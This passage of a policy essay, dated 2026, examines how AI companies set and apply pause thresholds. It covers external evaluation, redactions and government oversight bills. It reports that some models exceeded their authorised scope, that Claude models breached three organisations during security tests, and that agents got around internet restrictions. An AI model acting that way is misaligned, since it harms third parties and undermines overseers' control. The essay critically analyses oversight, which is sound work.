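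OpenAI also abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the best-timed response of the year, because the tests found the problem before customers got the model. But cancelling a public release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where all of these incidents began.

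Anthropic was slower to find its own failures. Its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, but the company disclosed this only on 30 July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

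Anthropic had also weakened its main promise to pause. Until February, it had pledged not to continue development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. No accident prompted this change. Anthropic argues, with some force, that a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new condition makes a pause least likely in a close race, when every company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

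President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack began. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, September 2026). Its oversight committee does not have to meet until more than six months after the attack.

In November Anthropic became a test of how a company applies its own threshold for automated research. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes what happened over about a week:

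- In an amended prospectus for its share offering, filed on 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold.
- METR published its assessment on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.
- On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
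- On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The last two judgements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. A trigger based on expectations is also more likely to fire before the danger arrives. But outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations, and a less careful company could use optimistic ones to put off a response.

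Anthropic's early warning threshold may have been triggered late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review about 16 weeks after that date. If progress had doubled in speed, those weeks would have brought as much progress as about seven months at the old pace.

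Governments have begun to prepare stronger powers. Pistillo and colleagues list two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give cabinet secretaries emergency authority over AI. California passed a law on independent verification organisations in September, and in November a state agency recommended requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. The federal bills are still proposals, so through most of 2026 the companies decided for themselves when to pause and restart.

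### Signs that a plan is failing

It is a bad sign when a company changes a threshold after reaching it. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a measure, such as when a test has become too easy. To show that it isn't just avoiding the response, a company can publish results under both the old and new definitions for a while and keep the old trigger in force until an outside evaluator approves the change. Weakening the response has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the same rule should apply to changes in promises such as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

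A public record makes such changes easier to spot. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished or substantially changed. In February, for example, Anthropic set a goal of becoming as good at finding ways around its models' safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders to whom it offers rewards for this work. It recorded the goal as complete in October, almost three months early. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

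Another warning sign is that nobody outside the company can verify its claims. METR had unusually good access and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, does not accept payment for its work. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had also planned to check how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through.

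Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. This is a good reason to withhold them from the public, but not from a regulator who is legally required to keep them confidential. If a company refuses even confidential checks, planners should assume they don't know whether it has crossed a threshold.

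A pause without clear conditions for ending is also a warning sign. OpenAI's August pause lasted a fixed two weeks, but that kind of pause can end before anyone has solved the problem. The end of its September pause depended on the company's confidence in its own safeguards, which outsiders can't measure and competition could affect. A better approach would combine a test with a date. For example, OpenAI could resume training once an outside evaluator had confirmed that agents could no longer get around the internet restrictions. If that hadn't happened within 90 days, the company and its regulator would have to explain publicly whether they were extending the pause, changing the test or abandoning the model.
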